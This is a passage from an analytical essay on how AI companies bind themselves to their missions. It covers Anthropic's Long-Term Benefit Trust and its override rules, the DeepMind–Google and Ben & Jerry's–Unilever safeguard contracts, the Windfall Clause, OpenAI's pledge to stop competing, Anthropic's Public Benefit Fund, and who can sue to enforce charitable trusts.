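In the certificate in force in October 2026, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. Anthropic needed the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. The trust agreement was not public, but loops presumed that it still contained some kind of override. If so, the rules had become harder for outsiders to find. Morley and colleagues had written in 2023 that the certificate and the private agreements all used the same amendment process.

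Mowshowitz's reading is the most important for the company as it is now. He concludes from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would help explain why the Class E stock exists. It has no claim on profits and, according to Popular AI, gives employees votes on specified protections. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

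If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved the override from investors to insiders. Morley and colleagues had justified the override as a way to protect stockholders if the trustees misused their power. Outside investors can no longer rely on it for that, since the founders control most general votes. But Anthropic's leaders and employees could use it together, even though the trust exists partly to keep a check on both.

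OpenAI's staff had no formal say over its board in November 2023, but they got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. In a similar dispute, Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and also vote. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety question and most of the staff wanted him back, the staff and founders might have a lawful way to take away the trust's power, and the trustees would know this before they acted.

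Giving employees this role also has advantages. Founders who need employees' consent to abolish the trust have less power than founders who can abolish it alone, and employees are well placed to notice if their leaders are trying to escape supervision. Trustees who choose their own successors can also make bad decisions, and without an override nobody could correct them. Much depends on whether employees would vote based on their understanding of the technology or to protect their savings in company shares.

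Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone not bound by its mission acquired the Class T stock. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would therefore keep their legal duty to balance profit against the mission, but they would owe their seats to someone who might not care about the mission.

### Criticisms and replies

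The trust's secrecy draws criticism even from people who sympathize with its aims. In October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement. The certificate mentions the voting agreement, which loops worried might require the trust to choose directors in a certain way. Outsiders cannot fully judge the trustees' independence without knowing whether they have signed such a commitment. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also calls the trust opaque.

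When Anthropic listed its shares, it had to describe its governance in a prospectus. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so this description is more reliable than a blog post. But a summary can omit exceptions that would decide a dispute, and the trust's critics had asked for the contracts themselves.

Critics also question how independent the trustees can be when Anthropic chose the first ones. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing them could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic responds that its board picked them after a year of searching and interviewing, and somebody had to make the first choice. Four of the five original trustees have since left.

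This reply is only partly convincing. Each group of trustees chooses the next after hearing from the company, so the founders' early influence could last long without further effort from them. Fried and Reiter's (2026) warning about self-appointed guardians also applies to the trust, since trustees could defeat the mission through bad judgment as easily as through loyalty to the founders.

Mowshowitz also complains that the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, is a leading AI safety researcher, but he left the trust and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The four trustees in October 2026 had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. The directors they and their predecessors chose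 come mainly from business and government.

These choices are defensible because the trustees don't evaluate models. Their main job is to pick directors who will ask hard questions and not give in under pressure, and someone who has run a central bank or a large charity may be good at that. Narasimhan runs a company that cannot sell a drug until regulators accept the evidence that it is safe, which is useful experience for a board that may have to delay a product. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, calls Bernanke a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. Investors would notice if a trustee of his standing resigned in protest, and that may give him more influence than the trust's formal powers do.

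Still, trustees need enough technical knowledge to recognize a false reassurance. A trustee without that knowledge will find it hard to tell who is right when managers and safety researchers disagree about what a test result means. The trustees could use their right to ask Anthropic for resources to get independent technical advice, but appointing an experienced safety researcher to the vacant seat would be simpler.

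### What the trustees have influenced

The trust's clearest effect so far is on who sits on the board. The trustees elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and stockholders might have chosen different people.

There is much less evidence that the trustees have affected what Anthropic does with its models. The company has made choices that fit the trust's purpose and probably cost it money. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding ways to attack computer systems. It also decided not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. But the Reuters report that Ya Libnan reprinted attributes these decisions to the company and doesn't mention any role for the trustees. The founders had strong views on safety before the trust existed and might have made the same choices without it.

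The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz reports, but only indirectly, because the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. No published account describes the trustees doing either to change a decision. The OpenAI Foundation has a slightly better record, because the chair of its safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

The lack of known cases doesn't prove that the trustees have no influence. They may have given private advice that changed a decision, and Anthropic would have little reason to publicize a disagreement. Managers may also have dropped plans that they expected the trust's directors to reject. But the lack of cases is equally consistent with trustees who rarely look closely or who agree with whatever management proposes. Anthropic could show which is true by publishing a yearly account of what the trustees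 asked for and how the company responded.

In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure. Public investors cannot vote to abolish the trust, but employees can now see daily how a delayed product affects the value of their shares. In Mowshowitz's interpretation, the founders need only the employees' support to overrule the trustees.

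## Safeguards agreed with a buyer: DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they still controlled the company. Founders who sell the whole business to a larger company have to bargain for safeguards instead, by making the sale conditional on the buyer's promise to leave certain decisions to an independent body. They have the most leverage before the sale closes, because they can still turn to another bidder. Afterwards the buyer owns the shares, funds the company and appoints its managers, so the founders can rely only on the contract.

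DeepMind's founders negotiated safeguards with Google when it bought the company in 2014, as the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had with Unilever, a consumer goods group, in 2000. Ice cream doesn't pose the risks that AI does, but the Ben & Jerry's contract is easier to study because it has produced years of court filings, whereas Google has never published its agreements with DeepMind.

### What Google promised DeepMind

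Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered it cash and computing power. Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of its AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in 2015 that the terms ruled out military and intelligence uses.

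The public learned of the ethics board through a leak, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed. The Guardian reported that three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board or whether it had met. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX in 2015. His chief of staff at the time, Sam Teller, told the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk came away convinced that Google did not intend to limit its own power. Musk was not a neutral witness, since he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google that December.

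The most far-reaching reported term, and the least certain, gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. According to 9to5Google's summary of the 1843 article, this was part of an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement also prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Futurism writes that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, and The Verge writes that the board would own the AGI. All three outlets rely on the 1843 article, which cited one unnamed person familiar with the deal as its source for the agreement.

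If that person was right, the agreement went further than OpenAI's AGI clause, because Google would have lost control of something it had bought outright, whereas Microsoft stood to lose a license. Somebody would still have had to decide when DeepMind had reached AGI, and none of these accounts defines the term.

### The talks that ended in 2021

DeepMind's leaders evidently wanted more than this agreement, because they spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal form. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, citing people familiar with the plans, that they had sought a structure like those used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google had just ended the talks. A DeepMind spokesperson acknowledged to The Verge that the company had discussed its structure over the years, but the terms are not on the record.

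DeepMind's published accounts help explain why Google could refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. To leave, it would have needed either Google's continued support or another backer of similar size.

After the talks ended, a council of mostly senior Google executives took over the ethical review of DeepMind's work. No public document explains what happened to the 2014 ethics board. In February 2025 Google revised its published principles to drop a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promise he had described ten years earlier was still in force.

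Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The laboratory now tests its models under its own Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks, and internal councils review what to do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. No outside body is publicly known to have the right to stop a release, a right the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has at OpenAI.

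### The board that Unilever accepted

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million. The company was known for progressive politics as well as ice cream, and Unilever won the bidding partly by agreeing to a board that would protect its "social mission". Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, set out how the contracts divided power:

| Matter | Independent board | Unilever |
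| --- | --- | --- |
| Social mission | Primary responsibility | Must not prevent the board from doing its job |
| Trademark licenses and other uses of the brand | Can block the chief executive if it reasonably finds a threat to the brand's essential integrity | Runs the business otherwise |
| Chief executive | Must be consulted | Appoints |
| Board seats | Nine directors who choose their own successors | Two, including the chief executive |
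| Finance, operations and everything not listed | None | Full control |

Unilever could remove one of the nine directors only if a majority of them asked it to. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, said the board's permanence distinguished the deal from similar ones: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the former directors filed jointly with the company's charity, quotes the remark.

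For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say they stopped the closure of a Vermont factory in 2008, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. These decisions cost Unilever money, but not enough for it to challenge the arrangement openly.

### From boycott to lawsuit

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board had wanted to say nothing about staying in Israel, but the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising to stay "through a different arrangement". The board could only object in a statement to NBC, because the people who ran the company's website worked for the chief executive.

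A year later, Unilever gave the licensee, Avi Zinger, permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The board sued, arguing that only it could approve such a use of the brand. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever could refuse a group if it had a reasonable objection. It refused her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

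The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza. It later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who cooperated with the board. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

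While the case continued, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which became Ben & Jerry's owner in December 2025. Magnum changed the bylaws to bar the re-election of anyone who had served more than nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining three independent directors resigned rather than sign. Magnum did not formally remove any of the six. By late January 2026 only two of eight directors were left, both with ties to the parent company or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

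### The ruling of August 2026

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth, holding that the independent directors had no right to bring them. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that the merger agreement limited the board to a list of powers that did not include suing in the company's name. Castel did not decide whether Unilever had censored the company.

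The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against breaches. But Unilever controlled almost everything Ben & Jerry's did after the sale, so if the independent directors cannot sue in the company's name, Unilever decides whether Ben & Jerry's will sue it.

The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and, on their own behalf, pursue payments they say Unilever missed under the 2022 settlement. A court could therefore still find that Magnum broke the agreement when it changed the bylaws. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, whom ESG Dive names as Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. All have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and economic justice, and they may prove independent-minded. But under the 2000 terms the independent directors were supposed to choose their own successors, and co-founder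 Ben Cohen says the company added these three improperly (Wells-Spackman (2026), *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A company spokesperson replied that the appointments follow the merger agreement.

The parent company also controlled the foundation's funding. Ben & Jerry's had given its charitable foundation about $5 million a year, though the contract clearly guaranteed donations for only ten years. Unilever cut off the funding in 2025, and the foundation had to leave its offices in July 2026. The foundation will suspend operations on December 31 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Ben & Jerry's has signaled that it intends to replace the foundation.

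### Terms that might have held

Better drafting could have closed some of these gaps. The sellers could have given the independent directors an explicit right to sue in the company's name and their own fund to pay for it. They could also have required the directors' consent to any change to the rules on who may serve. DeepMind's founders could have insisted on publishing their agreement, so that Google would at least have had to explain publicly why it was setting the terms aside.

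A buyer would have offered less money in return for each of these terms, and might have abandoned the deal. DeepMind most lacked a way to pay for its research without Google, and no contract could have supplied that. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed than either body in one respect, because it holds the shares that carry the right to appoint OpenAI's directors and so does not depend on another shareholder's promise.

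### The buyer's side

Unilever's managers were responsible for the savings of shareholders who had invested in a soap and food company. Ben & Jerry's board, which those shareholders had not elected and could not remove, took a position on one of the world's most divisive conflicts. At least six American states then said they would sell their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock.

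Unilever's 2025 audit found conflicts of interest and poor financial control at the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026). Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive conduct and of fostering a toxic culture. Mittal, who is suing both companies for defamation, says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. No court has ruled on these accusations. Fried and Reiter add that the boycott fell outside the mission the board was supposed to protect, which the contracts called "nonpartisan" and which had centered on matters such as farming, ingredients and charity. The directors answer that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on war and human rights long before the sale.

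Google had a simpler and arguably stronger case. It had paid for DeepMind, covered its losses for years and supplied its computers. Alphabet's directors would have struggled to justify handing its most valuable research to a body that had no duty to shareholders. They could also ask why a few people chosen by DeepMind's founders would be more accountable to humanity than a listed company that regulators can question and fine.

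But both buyers had agreed to the terms. Unilever offered the independent board to win the bidding, and its shareholders got a valuable brand in return. A duty to shareholders is a reason to refuse such a promise, or to pay less for a company that demands one, but it is a much weaker reason to break the promise after buying the company.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to criticize the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that all three companies took money from investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors, decide how much profit to give up for a mission. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little for the mission and give way to investors, staff or business partners. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. Nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to reward guardians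 for achieving it, and investors cannot replace guardians who fail. The guardians may therefore hurt investors and set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop selling its ice cream in the West Bank, but Zinger, the licensee, became the permanent owner of the business there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he came back with a friendlier board, and safety-minded researchers later left. Fried told Fortune that the old board had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it" (Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who saw that crisis from inside, have since founded their own AI companies, and neither gave guardians this kind of power.

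The paper leaves out other companies controlled by a charity or foundation. It excludes Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but it excludes them because the bodies that control them mostly want what investors want. Two of the three remaining cases went badly. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere. Fried also discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts they discuss.

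Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it appears. The paper cites Unilever's loss of almost $10 billion in market value shortly after the boycott announcement, but Unilever published disappointing results the same week, and Business Insider linked the 6 percent fall in its shares to rising commodity prices. The OpenAI example holds only if the directors acted for the sake of safety, but the outside review blamed a breakdown of trust.

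Both stories also fit a different explanation, that the guardians could start a dispute but lacked the power to win it. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott but could not stop Unilever from giving away the Israeli business, and OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff. Fried and Reiter would let investors remove guardians. One could equally give guardians the money, staff and legal rights to carry out their decisions, although a bad decision would then do more damage.

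Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors could end its trust. Fried expected trustees to back down if investors strongly objected to their plans. He and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together now hold the power to end the trust, outside investors have lost the check that Fried and Reiter valued.

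Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for the public, because rivals without guardians could sell any profitable products those companies gave up.

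## Pledges to share profits or stop competing

Competition would discourage restraint less if all the leading companies made the same promise in advance, since none would then lose business by keeping its word. A company can make such a promise without a special board or class of shares, but someone must be able to enforce it once keeping it becomes expensive.

### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues, who expanded it into a longer report in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise, while still far from rich, to donate part of any extremely large profits it later earned. O'Keefe and his colleagues define these as profits a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular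 attention to any harm done by the AI that produced the windfall.

The clause measures profits against world output. In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe put the threshold for a windfall at 1 percent of gross world product, which is the sum of all countries' GDP. The 2020 report's illustrative schedule starts lower, at 0.1 percent, and works like income tax brackets, so a higher rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these amounts:

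| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share donated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $3 trillion in one year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1,080 billion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $1,800 billion, which is $360 billion. It would donate about $371 billion, or 12 percent of its profit. In general, if P is the profit and W is world output, a company in the third bracket donates

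0.00009W + 0.2 × (P − 0.01W)

A few of the largest technology companies already earn about $120 billion a year before tax, so they are at the edge of the second bracket. But they would owe very little. A company with a profit of $200 billion would donate $800 million.

The clause applies to each year's profits separately, so it covers a sudden, enormous success but not a long period of merely very high profits. Under the illustrative schedule, a company that earned $100 billion a year for ten years would owe nothing on total profits of $1 trillion. OpenAI's return caps, by contrast, counted everything an investor had ever received. Under the terms reported in 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit would have received about $740 billion of that $1 trillion if the caps had stayed fixed.

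### Why a company might sign early

Signing early is cheap because the company gives up money that it will probably never earn. Suppose a young company's directors see a one-in-a-thousand chance of making $3 trillion in a year two decades from now. The pledged donation would be $371 billion, so its expected cost is $371 million, or about $55 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. If the company waits to sign until its directors see a 5 percent chance of reaching the same profit in ten years, the pledge will cost about $7 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

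While no one knows which company will win, each also has some reason to want the winner to share its profits. O'Keefe and his colleagues expected signatories to gain goodwill, an advantage in recruiting, and some protection against harsher treatment by governments. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise presents such mechanisms as a way for laboratories to show their commitment to the common good. It describes the clause as a middle-ground approach in case taxes cannot cope with windfall profits concentrated in a few companies.

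O'Keefe and his colleagues also think directors can lawfully sign the clause. Delaware law allows companies to give to charity, and judges usually leave a reasonable gift to the board's judgment. The low cost at the time of signing helps, since a promise worth $55 million is easier to defend than a gift of $371 billion. Once signed, the clause would be a contract, so later directors could not drop it just because they disliked it. The drafters would have to make sure the company got something in return, because American courts often refuse to enforce a bare promise of a gift.

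### How a signatory could escape

A signatory could try to move its profits to a company that had not signed. A careful contract would stop the crude methods by covering subsidiaries, successors and buyers of the business, and by using the worldwide profits in the audited accounts. The company has a reason not to understate those profits, because it wants them to look high when it sells shares.

Subtler breaches are harder to catch. Greenman, commenting on a forum discussion of the clause's legal remedies, agrees that a court could award damages if a company recognized windfall profits and then refused to pay. He worries about a breach that happens earlier, before the other party can show such an obvious loss. In his example, a shareholder privately believes that one business unit has a 30 percent chance of developing a product that would trigger the clause, but few others do. If the company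 sold that unit cheaply to an outsider, whoever was owed the donations would have to prove in court what an unproven product might have earned.

A company might also keep its profits low without hiding anything. It could take in a large share of the world's spending, use all of it to buy more computers, and owe nothing for many years while its power grew. A clause based on revenue would cover such a company, but it would also require payments from companies that were losing money.

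Rivals that don't sign a profit-sharing pledge could offer investors a better deal. The usual reply, also used to defend high return caps, is that investors care little about a limit that applies only in very unlikely outcomes, and that even then a signatory would keep more than half of its profit. But OpenAI's later investors demanded ordinary shares. A company could reduce the problem by signing on the condition that its main competitors sign too.

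Directors could also ask the other party to renegotiate the clause, as OpenAI did with Microsoft over AGI. A business partner will give up the public's money in exchange for something it wants, but a charity that exists only to collect and distribute windfall profits would have much less to gain from such a deal, and an attorney general would supervise it.

No contract can fully resolve the last worry, because courts rely on the state to enforce their orders, and a company that earned more than a tenth of world output might be richer than most governments.

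No major AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. More work has gone into who would receive the money. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes an entity that would hold the donations as the property of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. Its organizers were still working out the legal questions, governance and how to distribute the money. The clause also needs a party with the right to sue, and a body like this could fill that role.

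### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

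The promise could give the leading project time to test its system properly. Suppose that project is three months ahead of OpenAI and needs six months for testing. If OpenAI keeps racing, the leader must either cut the tests short or lose its lead. If OpenAI stops, the leader can finish testing, perhaps with the help of OpenAI's researchers and computers. But the promise would also give one project more power, and other competitors could keep racing.

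Almost every term of the promise is open to dispute. The Charter does not specify whose values count, how much caution makes a project safety-conscious, or whether assistance means money, staff, computing power or the models themselves. Most of the evidence of how close a rival is to AGI is in models the rival has not released. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do", so two companies that are about equally close could each believe they are ahead, and neither would have to stop.

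Anthropic is the obvious candidate because its stated purpose resembles OpenAI's. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes regulatory filings in which the company says it wants to help bring humanity "safely into an era" of transformative AI. OpenAI's leaders could reply that Anthropic is not ahead, that its values differ from theirs, or that a two-year forecast is guesswork, and no outsider could show that they were wrong.

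In November 2023, after OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman, they reportedly approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. The directors were trying to rescue a company in crisis, not responding to a rival that was about to build AGI.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a clear right to enforce the promise, which OpenAI made in a public statement, not in a contract with another laboratory. The agreements that investors and employees signed from 2019 put the Charter ahead of their financial interests. They would therefore have had trouble suing OpenAI for keeping the promise, but the agreements did not let anyone sue OpenAI for breaking it. In 2025 the attorneys general did not obtain a specific right to make OpenAI help a competitor. Ortutay's article mentions the similar case of Google, which put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, though the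 words were not legally binding.

Even a willing board would face obstacles. Competitors who agree not to compete can break antitrust law, so OpenAI and the other project might need regulators' approval, or would have to structure the help as a merger or joint venture. OpenAI could lawfully stop on its own, but it would still owe suppliers for computing power it no longer needed. Its directors would be fairly well protected against shareholder claims, because they must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

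By December 2026 OpenAI had not announced that a rival had met the condition, and it was competing with Anthropic and Google for customers, staff and computing power. Altman's main argument for dropping the return caps also undercuts the promise, because if many companies are going to build AGI, helping one of them doesn't end the race. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that competition, including from open Chinese models, could lead OpenAI and Anthropic to rethink some of their safety restrictions.

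The promise may still have some use, though relying on it would be a mistake. Employees can cite it when challenging their leaders, and a future board that wanted to stop competing could show that OpenAI had publicly said it might.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has set aside shares instead of promising a portion of future profits. It announced the plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), a month before its shares began trading. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion.

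Much of Anthropic's work for its mission, such as safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, also has commercial value, so it does that work inside the company. The fund is for spending that fits less well inside the company. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

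Anthropic's board may also enlarge the fund by adding 2 percent of the company's shares for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. That wording allows two readings. If each increase builds on the last, a tenfold rise in value permits five additions and brings the fund to 15 percent. If each increase equals half of the original baseline, the same rise permits 18 additions and brings the fund to 41 percent. The board could also choose to add nothing.

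A flat 5 percent share would give the public more than the Windfall Clause in most futures. If Anthropic paid out all its profits and taxes are ignored, the share would exceed the donation under the clause's illustrative schedule until profits reached about $1.5 trillion a year. At a profit of $1 trillion, the fund's shares would earn $50 billion, while the clause would require only $8.8 billion. At $3 trillion, the clause would require $371 billion, while the shares would earn $150 billion.

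But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as an entity within the company. While the fund holds the shares, Anthropic in effect owns 5 percent of itself. The other shareholders give up nothing until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. An independent charity that received some of these Class N shares would normally get votes with them, because they generally become Class A stock when transferred to an unaffiliated owner.

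The owner of an LLC decides what it does, subject to the LLC's own rules and any contracts. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, who would receive money and when, or what the baseline was. The company said it would publish more about governance and milestones in the coming months, along with a public benefit report.

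These decisions would most naturally fall to Anthropic's board. One of the trust's four directors needs further approval, which according to Ortutay comes from the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, so they would have a say over the deciding vote if they and the trustees disagreed about the fund.

Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. That flexibility would help if the best response to mass unemployment turns out to be cash payments or something else that charity law makes awkward. But LLCs have fewer disclosure duties than charitable foundations, the Associated Press noted in a report relayed by EconoTimes. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the AP that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.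 For example, the fund might give money to nonprofits that spend much of it on Anthropic's products, which would be hard to notice without detailed accounts.

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which would hold a broad range of investments and could pay the returns to citizens. According to EconoTimes, the paper leaves the financing to be worked out, so for now OpenAI has committed nothing to the fund.

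### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg, or of their wealth, according to ABC News. The difference is small for now, because nearly all of their wealth is probably Anthropic stock.

The pledges are larger than the fund. Each founder held about 240 million shares in October 2026, so 80 percent of their combined holdings is about 1.34 billion shares, or about 8 percent of the company, worth some $112 billion at the offering price. Employees can also pledge shares, which Anthropic matches, and about half of the staff take part, according to ABC News. Anthropic puts the total, including the fund, at roughly 20 percent of its shares. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledges leaves about 7 percent for the employees' pledges and the match.

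Each of Anthropic's founders will presumably choose where their donations go. They have not publicly named recipients or a deadline, and no contract between a founder and a charity is publicly known. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has relied on it, but nobody can sue over a general intention to give, and such an intention would not bind a founder's heirs. Still, breaking the pledge could hurt the founders' reputations, and keeping it would not reduce their power under Anthropic's voting rules.

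### Whether an outsider could compel performance

The promises compare as follows:

| Promise | Who could go to court | Could an outsider compel performance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall Clause | The charity or trust named in the contract | Yes, if it could prove what the company owed, but no major company has signed |
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist | Nobody with a clear right | No |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nobody outside the company has a known right to payment | No |
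| Founders' 80 percent pledges | A charity, if a founder had made it a specific promise | Not on the terms known so far |

Anthropic could make its pledge more binding without waiting for a windfall. If it gave the 846.8 million shares to an independent charity, it could not take them back, and an attorney general could step in if the charity misused them. But Anthropic would lose the freedom to decide later how to spend the money, which it chose an LLC to keep. As a compromise, it could keep the LLC and sign a contract with an outside trustee that sets a minimum yearly payment and lets the trustee sue for it.

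## Who can enforce the constraints in court

Attorneys general can already sue to protect the assets of OpenAI's charity. They have this role because a charitable trust exists to benefit the public, which "cannot speak for itself", as several of them explain in a joint letter published by the Minnesota Attorney General.

A few other people can also sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, explained the California rules in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reprinted by FindLaw. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court let trustees of a medical college sue too, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. The court worried that the general public would bring harassing lawsuits, but trustees are few and already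 responsible for the charity's affairs.

By the same reasoning, a single director of the OpenAI Foundation could probably sue the other directors in California. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are the most likely to do so, because the rest also sit on the company's board and would be challenging their own decisions.

Donors have a weaker position. American courts traditionally did not let them enforce a charitable trust, but the rule has been loosening. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery, after the university failed to appoint anyone qualified. A widely used summary of trust law, revised in 2012, lists donors among those who may sue.

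For some claims, the attorney general also decides who else may sue. A California statute covers deals in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. Current directors and officers can sue under it if they bring the attorney general into the case. So can anyone the attorney general grants "relator" status, which is permission to sue in the public's name. Musk and Shivon Zilis, another former OpenAI director, asked Attorney General Rob Bonta for that status. He had not answered by March 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their claim because neither still held a position at OpenAI.

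### When a donation creates a trust

A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property for a charitable purpose and intends the recipient to be legally bound to use it for that purpose. Many donations are outright gifts instead. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million for its general needs, the hospital can spend the money on anything its founding documents allow. If the donor gives the $1 million to support medical research, the gift creates a trust, and spending it on a parking garage would breach that trust.

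Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, mostly as quarterly payments of $5 million and as $12.7 million in office rent. He argued that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, publishing its technology for anyone to use. OpenAI answered that he had given it for the organization's general purposes.

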